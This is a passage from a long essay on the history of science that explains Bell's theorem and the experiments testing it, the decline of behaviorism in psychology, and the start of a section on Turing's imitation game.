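He started from an argument that Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen had published in 1935. Quantum mechanics allows two particles to be entangled, so that they share a single state even when far apart. Measuring one lets an experimenter predict the result of measuring the other. Einstein thought that measuring one particle could not affect a distant one, an assumption physicists call locality. He concluded that the distant particle must have had the predicted property all along, and that quantum mechanics was incomplete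 because it left this property out.

Bell proved that no local theory of this kind can reproduce every prediction of quantum mechanics. The simplest version of the proof, called CHSH, comes from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, and is named after their initials.

Suppose a source sends two photons in opposite directions, each toward a polarizer. Score +1 if a photon passes and −1 if it does not. The left polarizer has two possible settings, and *A* and *A*′ are the scores that the left photon would get at each. *B* and *B*′ are the scores for the right photon. If the photons carry these answers with them and neither polarizer affects the distant photon, all four numbers are fixed for each pair. Now consider

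*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′).

If *B* and *B*′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. An experimenter can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but choosing the settings at random gives a fair sample of each. The combination of the four averages is called *S*.

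For suitably entangled photons, quantum mechanics predicts that the average product is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarizers. Set the left one at 0° or 45° and the right one at 22.5° or −22.5°. Three of the combinations differ by 22.5° and give cos 45°, about 0.71. The fourth differs by 67.5° and gives cos 135°, about −0.71. The minus sign in the formula turns this into another +0.71, so

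*S* = 4 × (1/√2) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

This is also the most that quantum mechanics allows. Bell and others later showed that the limit of 2 still holds if the photons carry probabilities instead of fixed answers, so the theorem does not depend on determinism.

Few physicists paid attention to the theorem. According to Freire, only three papers cited it before 1969. One was by Bell himself, and the other two missed its point. Even Bohm did not take it up at first. In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley measured entangled photons with almost the right apparatus to test it, but only with the polarizers at 0° and 90° to each other, where local theories can match quantum mechanics.

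### The experiments

Clauser, then finishing a doctorate in astrophysics at Columbia, wanted to refute quantum mechanics. Shimony thought the odds were a million to one against him. At Berkeley, Clauser and Stuart Freedman modified the Kocher–Commins experiment and ran it for 200 hours. Their results agreed with quantum mechanics. At Harvard, Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin got a result that contradicted it, but they did not trust their result and never published it. Clauser repeated their experiment in 1976, still hoping to contradict quantum mechanics, but his results agreed with it again. In the same year, Edward Fry and Randall Thompson in Texas used a new kind of laser to collect enough data in 80 minutes.

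The early experimenters used different versions of Bell's limit, so the numbers in the first three rows below are not values of *S*:

| Experiment | Limit for local theories | Quantum prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Clauser, 1972 | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.300 ± 0.008 |
| Clauser, 1976 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.009 |
| Fry and Thompson, 1976 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.046 ± 0.014 |
| Alain Aspect and colleagues, 1982 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.697 ± 0.015 |
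| Ronald Hanson's group in Delft, 2015 | 2 | At most 2.83 | 2.42 ± 0.20 |

The sociologist Bill Harvey argued that scientists' social surroundings could influence even the content of such results. Freire replies that both Clauser and Holt got results they did not expect, which is a good answer in this case. Harvey's approach works better for what happened afterwards. The Harvard pair circulated their anomalous result only as a preprint and did not claim to have refuted quantum mechanics, largely because they trusted the theory more than their own apparatus.

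Clauser could not find a permanent academic post. His former supervisor wrote to prospective employers that experiments on quantum mechanics were "junk science", and a department chairman asked whether his work was real physics. Jobs in American physics were also scarce in the early 1970s, so prejudice against the subject was not the only reason. The writer David Wick asked several of the experimenters whether the work had hurt their careers, and each said no. The historian Olival Freire disagrees, and the letters he cites from the time are better evidence than their later recollections. When Aspect told Bell in the mid-1970s that he planned a new experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position.

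In earlier experiments the polarizers stayed in place for long periods, so some unknown signal might have carried each polarizer's setting to the distant photon. To close this loophole, Aspect switched the settings during his last experiment, also in 1982, about every ten billionths of a second, faster than light could travel the 12 meters between them. But the switching was not truly random, and his detectors missed most of the photons, so the ones he caught might have been unrepresentative.

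In 2015 three groups closed both of these loopholes at once. In Delft, Hanson's group used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometers apart and obtained a usable reading on every trial. They collected only 245 trials, so their result had roughly a 4 percent chance of arising under a local theory. Groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, used photons and ran far more trials. The Vienna group put the corresponding chance below 10⁻³⁰. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger, who led the Vienna work, shared the Nobel Prize in 2022, fifty years after Clauser's first result.

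### What the experiments exclude

The experiments refuted theories in which each measurement has one result, nothing done to one particle affects a distant one faster than light, and the choice of measurement settings is independent of the particles' hidden properties. One could still reject the last assumption by supposing that the particles and the devices that choose the settings were coordinated long in advance. Few physicists find this plausible, because it would undermine most other experiments too.

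Experiments have therefore ruled out Einstein's hope for a local completion of quantum mechanics, as clearly as physics can rule anything out. But the interpretations in the first table all survive. Bohm's theory and collapse theories are explicitly nonlocal. Everett denied that a measurement has only one result. Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation deny that a photon has a definite result for a measurement nobody makes. All these views predict a value of *S* above 2, and all except collapse theories predict exactly the same value.

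Physicists even disagree about the premises of Bell's theorem. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013), in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, asked 33 people at a 2011 conference in Austria what the experiments testing the theorem mean, and 52 percent chose "unperformed measurements have no results" as one of their answers. Norsen and Nelson (2013), in *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, put the same question to 76 people at a conference in Germany. There, 3 percent chose that answer and 74 percent chose some form of nonlocality. Norsen and Nelson found this the most surprising difference between the two polls because it concerns what a mathematical proof assumes rather than which theory someone prefers.

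### A practical reason to care

From the 1980s on, physicists found uses for the features of quantum mechanics that had seemed most philosophical. In 1991 Artur Ekert proposed using Bell's theorem to protect secret messages. Two people measure entangled photons and use some of the results as the key for a code. They compare the rest to calculate *S*. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way breaks the entanglement, which lowers *S* to 2 or below and reveals the eavesdropping.

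Kaiser describes another result that came from outside mainstream physics. In the 1970s a group of underemployed physicists in Berkeley, whose meetings Clauser attended, discussed Bell's theorem along with telepathy and other fringe subjects. One of them, Nick Herbert, proposed a way to send messages faster than light by copying photons. While looking for his mistake, other physicists proved in 1982 that nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. This is now a basic principle of quantum cryptography.

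In the Austrian poll, 76 percent called quantum information "a breath of fresh air" for quantum foundations, the most popular answer to any question. Schlosshauer and colleagues add that quantum information brought foundations research money and respectability. In the German poll, only 15 percent agreed that it was a breath of fresh air, and 54 percent thought it was useful but irrelevant to foundations.

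Quantum computing has not produced evidence for any one interpretation over the others. In 2024 Hartmut Neven of Google suggested that the speed of his company's new quantum chip supports the idea of parallel universes. But Everett's many-worlds theory and its main rivals predict the same output from the chip, so its speed cannot be evidence for one of them over the rest.

### Counting opinions

Physicists have held polls on interpretation since 1997, when Tegmark questioned people at a workshop in Maryland. He called his poll highly unscientific because some people voted more than once and many abstained. The percentages given below for his poll are shares of 48 votes.

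| Poll | Answers | Copenhagen | Everett | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| Austrian conference, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 18% | 0% |
| German conference, 2013 | 76 | 4% | Few | 63% |
| *Nature* survey, 2025 | Over 1,100 | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Bohm's theory went from no support in the Austrian poll to a majority in the German one two years later because the conferences drew different people. Zeilinger, who takes an epistemic view, organized the first, and prominent supporters of Bohm helped organize the second. Norsen and Nelson conclude that such polls mostly reflect who was invited. Sommer (2013), in *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics*, asked the same questions at a meeting in a remote hut in the Black Forest and also warned that the answers were not representative.

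Surveys by e-mail avoid this problem, but few people answer them. Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016), in *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, wrote to 1,234 physicists at eight universities and received 149 replies. *Nature* wrote to more than 15,000 researchers and also invited people at a centenary meeting, but only about 7 percent answered. Those who never think about interpretation were probably the least likely to reply. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) makes this point about the "shut up and calculate" school. It also reports that opinions are divided in every generation, so the dispute seems unlikely to end just because older physicists retire.

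Only 24 percent of respondents to the *Nature* survey thought their favorite interpretation was correct, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article. The others considered it merely adequate or useful. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29 percent said the wavefunction represents something real and 63 percent said only information, so the largest camp is divided on one of the main questions. Just 20 percent of those who had done research on foundations or philosophy chose Copenhagen. Much of the agreement to leave the question aside evidently survives among people who use quantum mechanics every day, though 86 percent of respondents agreed that trying to interpret it is worthwhile.

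### Testing collapse theories

Collapse theories are the exception to the stalemate because they predict small effects that ordinary quantum mechanics does not. Each collapse gives a particle a slight push. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025), a program of the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, explains that charged particles should emit radiation as a result. Physicists can look for this radiation with detectors built deep underground for other purposes.

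In the most studied model, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), the rate of collapse, λ, and the distance over which it acts, *r*<sub>C</sub>, are adjustable. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a search with a large tank of liquid xenon meant for detecting dark matter. The search found that λ/*r*<sub>C</sub>² must be less than 0.003 per second per square meter. For the usual *r*<sub>C</sub> of a ten-thousandth of a millimeter, λ must then be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second. That limit is about a third of the 1986 theory's rate of one collapse in 10¹⁶ seconds.

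This would nearly rule out the simplest form of CSL, because if λ were much smaller, collapse would be too slow to explain why measurements have single results. But the limit assumes that the random pushes include very rapid ones, which produce the X-rays. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) notes that a theorist can easily avoid the limit by assuming that the pushes have a maximum frequency. Experiments with cold atoms, tiny cantilevers and a test spacecraft called LISA Pathfinder set weaker limits that do not depend on the very rapid pushes. The same paper proposes a new test with an ultracold gas that could detect a λ of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) proposes using two charged nanospheres, which might reach 2 × 10⁻¹² and perhaps 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neither experiment has been done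 yet, and even 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ is about a thousand times weaker than the limit from xenon.

Bohm had escaped refutation in a similar way. In 1966 he and Jeffrey Bub proposed a hidden-variable theory whose predictions would differ from those of quantum mechanics if two measurements were made within about 10⁻¹³ seconds of each other. The Harvard physicist Costas Papaliolios tested this the next year and found no difference. Bohm answered that the figure had been only a guess. Papaliolios gave him credit for naming one, because a theorist who doesn't can always choose a time too short to test. Collapse theorists can adjust their theory less freely, since it fails if they have to make collapse too slow.

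### Whether the truce was worth it

The best argument for the truce is that its supporters were mostly right about the physics. Commins had told Clauser that thousands of experiments already confirmed quantum mechanics, and Clauser's own experiment confirmed it again. If hundreds of physicists in the 1950s had turned from semiconductors and particles to the measurement problem, most would probably have found little. Renato Renner, who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics, told *Nature* that if everyone were like him, nobody would have a quantum computer.

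The argument against leaving the question aside rests on how easy Bell's theorem is. The algebra takes a few lines, and physicists had everything they needed for it by 1935, but many of them relied for thirty years on a proof with a serious gap. For ten of those years, Bell's supervisor steered him to other work. After Bell published, it took five years for anyone to design a proper test, although the Berkeley apparatus needed little more than different angles.

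The truce may have delayed the uses of entanglement by some years, but probably not by the thirty that separate Einstein's argument from Bell's theorem. Quantum cryptography and computing also needed lasers, good photon detectors and a theory of computation, some of which did not exist until the 1960s or later. The first scheme for quantum cryptography, published in 1984, did not use Bell's theorem.

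The damage came from treating agreement on the calculations as a reason to stop others from asking what they meant. The agreement itself did no harm, since Bell used the same calculations as everyone else. The field supported thousands of people doing calculations and could also have supported a dozen studying their meaning. Fry's first application to the National Science Foundation failed because reviewers thought the agency should not waste money on fruitless pursuits. He then applied elsewhere, describing his experiment mainly as a way of developing techniques for studying atoms, and got the money.

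## Changing what a field studies: the decline of behaviorism

Psychologists in the middle of the twentieth century changed what they studied, unlike the physicists who set aside the interpretation of quantum mechanics and went on studying the same atoms with the same equations. Behaviorists wanted psychology to be a science of behavior, and they argued for decades about how animals learn. From the late 1950s, more and more psychologists studied memory, attention and language as processes in the mind. Experiments refuted some claims made by some behaviorists, but researchers were already leaving for other reasons, although textbooks often say that experiments refuted behaviorism.

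### Four behaviorists

Behaviorists disagreed about a great deal, but *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020) lists three points that most of them accepted: psychology should be a natural science, psychologists should study behavior instead of mental phenomena, and they should rely only on evidence that anyone can observe. The last point excludes introspection, in which people report on their own minds.

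John B. Watson coined the word "behaviorism" and published its manifesto in 1913. He wanted psychologists to be able to predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. Malone (2014) argues in *Did John B. Watson Really "Found" Behaviorism?* that Watson never claimed to have founded the psychology of behavior and was more an example of it than its originator.

Clark Hull tried to give psychology mathematical laws. In his 1943 theory, an animal forms a habit when a response reduces a need such as hunger, and its tendency to respond is the strength of the habit multiplied by its drive. A well-trained rat that has just eaten has a strong habit but almost no drive, so it hardly runs.

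Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what and form something like a map of a maze. He and Hull both placed "intervening variables" between stimulus and response, but Hull took his to stand for processes in the body, whereas Tolman took his to be real but unconscious mental states.

B. F. Skinner avoided intervening variables and looked for regularities in how often an animal does something and what follows when it does. Many behaviorists ignored thoughts and feelings on grounds of method, but Skinner treated them as private events that obey the same principles as other behavior. He still called himself "not a cognitive psychologist", as *The Search for Cognitive Terminology* records.

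A result that refuted Hull's position might not count against Skinner's. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme positions and leave out the generation of Hull and Tolman.

### Learning without a reward

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found food only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

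The rats could hardly have learned the whole maze from a single meal. Tolman concluded that they had learned it during the first ten days but had no reason to show it. He called this latent learning. The result was hard to reconcile with the view that animals learn only when a reward follows.

Hull's supporters replied that the rats without food had improved slightly, so perhaps something else had rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. They also argued that food might make rats keener to use a habit they already had. Hull later added the size of the reward to his formula as a factor to be multiplied by habit and drive. Suppose habit is 0.5, drive is 1, and this new factor jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the food appears. The tendency to run correctly then rises from 0.1 to 0.4 overnight, although the habit is no stronger.

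This is a fair reply, but it concedes Tolman's main distinction, between what an animal has learned and what it does. Psychologists ran dozens more experiments with other designs; some showed latent learning and others did not. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He considers it a persistent error to claim that these experiments proved reward unnecessary for learning.

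### Places or responses

A related dispute was over what a rat learns when it finds its way to food. Hull thought it learns a movement, such as turning right, while Tolman thought it learns where the food is. A maze shaped like a plus sign can distinguish the two. Suppose a rat learns to find food in the east arm by starting from the south arm and turning right. If it then starts from the north arm, it will turn left into the east arm if it has learned the place, or right into the west arm if it has learned the movement.

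Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish used this idea in 1946. They started rats from both ends of the maze. Eight rats always found food in the same place, and all of them learned the task within eight trials. Another eight always found food by turning the same way, wherever that led. Five of these had still not learned after 72 trials.

Other laboratories found that rats learned turns more readily than places. The difference seemed to depend on the visual cues in the room. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, a thesis that reviews the early studies, says that much of this research found place learning dominant where such cues were plentiful.

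The same three researchers also reported in 1946 that rats could take shortcuts. They blocked the familiar route to food and opened 18 new paths that fanned out. About a third of the rats chose the one that led almost straight to where the food had been. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce this result, a fact few psychologists know. The original apparatus also had a lamp near the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light.

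By 1952 the behaviorist Howard Kendler was calling the question of what is learned a "theoretical blind alley". He regarded intervening variables such as "map" and "habit" as convenient summaries of observations, so in his view nobody could discover which of them a rat really had.

Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of cues in mazes*, proposed a way to end the dispute by concluding that rats use whatever cues are relevant and are by nature neither place learners nor response learners. In a theory he had published two years earlier, the speed of learning depends on the share of the available cues that are relevant to the task. Suppose a room offers six units of place cues such as windows, two units of cues from the rat's own movements, and two units that don't help in any task. The relevant share is then 6/10 if food stays in one place and 2/10 if it always requires the same turn. Curtains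 that reduce the place cues to one unit change these shares to 1/5 and 2/5, and the turn becomes easier to learn than the place.

Restle's account explained why different laboratories had obtained opposite results, and the argument faded. It was already nearly exhausted, since each side could attribute the other's findings to features of the testing room. But Restle did not settle whether rats have mental maps, because a rat can reach the right place without one by walking toward a familiar window.

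Four decades later, neuroscientists found that rats learn both things. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, trained rats in a plus-shaped maze from a single starting arm. They tested them from the opposite arm on the eighth day and again on the sixteenth. Before each test they injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, which temporarily silenced one of two brain regions:

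| Treatment | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No region silenced | Mostly went to the place | Mostly made the turn |
| Hippocampus silenced | No clear preference | Mostly made the turn |
| Caudate nucleus silenced | Mostly went to the place | Mostly went to the place |

The rats relied first on the place and later on the turn. The last cell is the most interesting because it shows that they still knew the place on day 16, when they would normally have turned out of habit. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* suggests that the old dispute can be resolved this way, since mammals have several fairly independent memory systems. A later study on a maze with radiating arms, *Place versus response learning revisited*, also found strong learning of both kinds in well-trained rats. Hull and Tolman had each described part of what rats do, but each had wrongly expected his part to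 cover nearly everything.

### Raccoons, sweet water and speech

Keller and Marian Breland had studied with Skinner and then set up a business training animals for shows and advertising. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described animals that learned a trick for food and later performed it badly. A raccoon learned to put a coin in a box, but when it had two coins it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box instead of letting go. Pigs dropped their wooden coins and rooted them along the ground. These habits delayed the food, so they should have disappeared according to a simple theory of reward, but they got worse.

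The Brelands concluded that trained behavior drifts toward an animal's instincts. Behaviorists could answer that Skinner had never denied instinct, and that Pavlovian conditioning explains the drift. If a coin regularly comes before food, an animal may start to treat the coin as food. Raccoons rub and dip their food and pigs root for theirs, so they would do the same with coins. This seems a good explanation of the Brelands' cases, although a trainer has to know the species to predict how it will misbehave.

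John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats sweetened water and arranged for a light to flash and a relay to click whenever they drank. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Although all the rats had experienced the same signals, those that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while those that had been shocked did the reverse. The experiment showed that many learning theorists had been wrong to assume that animals can connect any signal with any consequence about equally easily.

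The rats in Garcia and Koelling's experiment had learned by conditioning, and the experiment measured only how much they drank. Behaviorists could account for the result by adding to their theory that evolution has prepared animals to make some connections more easily than others. They didn't have to describe what went on in a rat's mind.

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with principles from his work on rats and pigeons. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a 1959 review that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a clear meaning in the laboratory but lose it when Skinner applies them to speech. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it hangs too low. Skinner would have to say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. But he could identify the property only after hearing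 the remark, so he had not predicted anything. Chomsky added that children quickly learn to produce and understand sentences they have never heard, often with little correction from adults.

The behaviorist Kenneth MacCorquodale did not publish his reply until 1970. He argued that Chomsky had spent much of the review attacking Hull's theory that rewards work by reducing needs, which Skinner rejected. He added that Skinner had presented his account of speech as an unconfirmed hypothesis. He also argued that what people say about the painting depends on who is listening and on what they have said and heard before, so nobody should expect to predict the remark from the painting alone.

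MacCorquodale was right about Hull, and his answer deals with the painting fairly well. It is much less convincing about grammar. Skinner had suggested that speakers learn sentence frames and fill them with new words, but neither he nor MacCorquodale worked out how children arrive at the right frames or combine them. The answer also came eleven years after Chomsky's review, and by 1970 few linguists or young psychologists were still interested in a defense of Skinner's book.

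The findings and arguments count against separate claims:

| | Claim it counts against | Who held the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Animals learn only when a reward follows | Hull, in his earlier theory |
| The Brelands' animals | Rewards can shape almost any behavior, whatever the species | Many of Skinner's early followers |
| Taste and illness | Animals connect any signal with any consequence equally easily | Learning theorists of several schools |
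| Chomsky's review | Principles from animal experiments are enough to explain speech | Skinner |

None of the four counts against the view that psychologists should rely on publicly observable evidence. Chomsky came closest to refuting the view that psychologists can explain behavior without describing mental processes, because it is hard to see how to describe speakers' ability to form new sentences without attributing some knowledge of grammar to them.

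### New questions, students and money

Historians who doubt that experiments ended behaviorism usually credit other fields. In 1992 Thomas Leahey argued in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* that the main causes of change lay outside psychology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early theorem-proving program, first published their work in computer science and economics, and Chomsky was a linguist. George Miller, a psychologist, dated the birth of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, when Newell, Simon and Chomsky spoke at a meeting on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

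Information theory gave psychologists new things to measure. It counts information in bits, so identifying one of eight equally likely tones conveys three bits, because 2³ is 8. Miller reported in 1956 that listeners can reliably identify only about six tones of different pitch. When experimenters add more tones, listeners make more mistakes, and the information they take in stays at about 2.5 bits. The experiment needs only sounds and answers, so a behaviorist could have run it, but Miller was asking how much a person can take in at once, while behaviorists studied how responses become stronger.

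Psychologists took from computers the idea that the mind stores, retrieves and transforms information, and used computers to study how it might do this. American Scientist's *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (1998) mentions precise measurement of reaction times among the methods computers made possible. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorize up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was one of them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg inferred that people check every memorized digit, even after finding a match. Psychologists have since proposed other explanations, but the experiment showed that a claim about mental steps could be exact enough to test.

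It also helped that computers are machines. Many behaviorists had distrusted talk of purposes and ideas because it seemed to require a soul or a little person in the head. A program could compare its present state with a goal and act to reduce the difference without either one.

Cognitive research then attracted students and money. In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, and from the late 1970s the Sloan Foundation spent millions of dollars on cognitive science. Howard Gardner, who wrote a history of the movement in 1985, thought that it had prevailed by winning over the most gifted students of the next generation. This is compatible with the textbook explanation, because students may well avoid a subject that seems to be in trouble, but they could not have learned what to study instead from behaviorism's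 failures alone.

### What the counts show

Several researchers have tried to measure the decline. Friman and colleagues (1993), in *Changes in Modern Psychology*, compared citations to leading behavioral, cognitive and psychoanalytic journals from 1979 to 1988. Citations to the cognitive journals rose, but citations to the behavioral journals remained high and showed no downward trend.

Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik (1999) reached a different conclusion. They concentrated on four publications that psychologists of all kinds read, and used three measures for 1967 to 1995. They searched the articles for behavioral terms such as "reinforcement" and "conditioning" and for cognitive terms such as "cognitive", did the same for doctoral dissertations, and counted how often the four publications cited each school's main journals. American Scientist reports that cognitive psychology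 overtook behavioral psychology in about 1971 on the first two measures and in about 1979 on the third.

Both studies can be right, because behaviorists may have kept citing each other's work in their own journals while other psychologists paid less attention to it. Neither study covers the years in which behaviorism supposedly dominated psychology.

Braat and colleagues therefore started in 1920 and analyzed 119,278 articles published through 1970. To avoid deciding for themselves who was a behaviorist, they measured how often articles cited two authors together, compared with what chance would produce. For example, if 100 of 1,000 articles cite Hull and 50 cite his ally Kenneth Spence, about 5 should cite both by chance. If 40 do, psychologists evidently see a connection. A computer program then sorted the roughly 200 most-cited authors of each decade into clusters, one or two of which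 contained nearly all the well-known behaviorists.

| Decade | Behaviorist share of most-cited authors | Share of the largest cluster | Citations to the behaviorist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 19% | 32% | 2,280 |
| 1930s | 25% | 38% | 8,363 |
| 1940s | 28% | 33% | 9,157 |
| 1950s | 27% | 43% | 18,696 |
| 1960s | 28% | 35% | 35,549 |

The largest cluster in every decade consisted mostly of people who measured intelligence or personality. Behaviorists were never the largest group, and they had not declined by 1970. Skinner, the best known of them today, was not among the five most-cited authors in his own cluster in the 1950s or 1960s.

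The figures probably exaggerate the number of behaviorists. Articles often cite opponents together, and in the 1940s the behaviorist cluster included several critics from the Gestalt school, which studied how people perceive whole patterns. But the figures may understate the influence of behaviorism, because a school can set the standards for good experiments without its members writing most of the articles. The share of typically behaviorist words among the most common words in titles grew until at least the 1950s. Braat and colleagues warn that "dominance" is too vague for any one measure to settle whether behaviorism was dominant.

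Their data end just before the years in which Robins and his colleagues saw cognitive psychology take the lead, so the two results are compatible. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues later applied the same method to 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990 and found a major shift in citation patterns between about 1955 and 1975. Psychology's output grew from about 6,000 articles in the 1920s to more than 60,000 in the 1960s, so behaviorists could publish more every decade while their work became a smaller share of what a new student encountered.

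### Whether there was a revolution

Many psychologists call the change the "cognitive revolution". They borrow the idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until unsolved puzzles cause a crisis and a new framework replaces it. Leahey thinks hardly any of this happened in psychology. Behaviorists had no shared framework to overthrow, since they disagreed about what a theory should contain and what its terms refer to. He also found no experimental puzzle that behaviorists failed to solve and cognitive psychologists then solved. In his reading, people who had already adopted the new approach designed experiments to persuade the others.

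He also looked for evidence that psychologists noticed a revolution while it was happening. They began to speak of one only in the later 1960s, after reading Kuhn. One of them recalled that everybody at his research center in Minnesota carried a copy of Kuhn's book. Outside the United States, there was little behaviorism to revolt against. When Miller attacked behaviorism in a talk at Oxford in 1963, his audience was puzzled. He later learned that England had only three behaviorists and that none of them had attended.

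Leahey sees cognitive psychology as a continuation of behaviorism. By the 1950s some behaviorists already explained human behavior by chains of unobserved responses inside the person, and many early cognitive psychologists came from this group or studied with its members. Cognitive psychologists still tested their theories against behavior, much as Alan Turing had proposed judging whether machines think by how they behave. George Mandler, a prominent cognitive psychologist, said that he had no direct access to anyone else's experience, only to their behavior, and that "in that sense, everybody is a behaviorist today".

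This is persuasive about method. But Leahey sets a high standard for a revolution, including speed, international reach and awareness at the time, and much of the disagreement is about whether the word requires all that. Whatever they call the change, both sides can agree that an experimental psychologist in 1950 was likely to be studying how rats learn, and that by 1980 that psychologist's students were likely to be studying human memory. They can also agree that the students thought it legitimate to explain behavior by stored information, which Skinner never accepted.

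### What continued

Skinner's followers formed a separate field, behavior analysis, with its own journals from 1958 and an association from 1974. Its best-known application is the treatment of autistic children, which is controversial because many autistic adults object to training children to behave less autistically. More than 60,000 people now hold the field's main professional certificate. Clinical psychologists outside the field also treat phobias by gradually exposing patients to what they fear, a method that came from research on conditioning.

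The theory of conditioning itself went on developing. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned almost nothing about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them. If *V* is the reward an animal expects and *r* is the reward it gets, the expectation changes by

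α(*r* − *V*),

where α is the speed of learning. With α at 0.5 and a reward of 1, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and so on toward 1. The same reasoning applies to shocks. Kamin's rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so the light had nothing to teach them.

Computer scientists extended this rule to follow expectations from moment to moment. The error at each moment is then the reward received, plus the change in how much reward the animal expects to come. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain brain cells in monkeys behave as if they signal this error. The cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth 1, follows shortly afterward:

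| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 1 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 1 | −1 |

The cells' firing matched each row. At first they fired when the juice arrived. Later they fired in response to the light instead of the juice, and if the juice didn't come, they briefly stopped firing when it was due.

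The theory that dopamine signals surprise about rewards became one of the most successful in neuroscience, but it is now in dispute. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals work backward from a reward to its likely causes. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience. If dopamine signaled surprise, the response should not have grown, because the mice had no reason to find the sugar water more surprising over time. The same laboratory later reported that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so a mouse given a tenth as many rewards in the same period can learn about as much.

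Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which a smell predicted water. When they added extra water without warning, the mice responded less to the smell, and their dopamine response to it also fell. When another smell announced the extra water, neither response fell. Qian and colleagues argue that the new theory cannot explain this difference and that the older one can, if it correctly describes what a mouse expects between smells. The dispute therefore depends partly on how a mouse keeps track of its situation while nothing is happening, which is the kind of inner state that Tolman wanted to study and Skinner wanted to do without.

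## Putting a testable question in place of a vague one: Turing and thinking machines

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing tried to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with a more exact one that could be tested. He described a conversation game and asked whether a computer could do well at it. He announced this substitution at the start and gave reasons for it, unlike the psychologists who gradually moved away from behaviorism without deciding to in advance. Computers have now passed versions of his test, but people still argue about whether machines understand, have general intelligence or are conscious.

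### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first considered defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words. He thought this would mean using an opinion poll to decide whether machines can think, which he called absurd.

Turing's game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with both. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman. She tries to help, and the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick the person.

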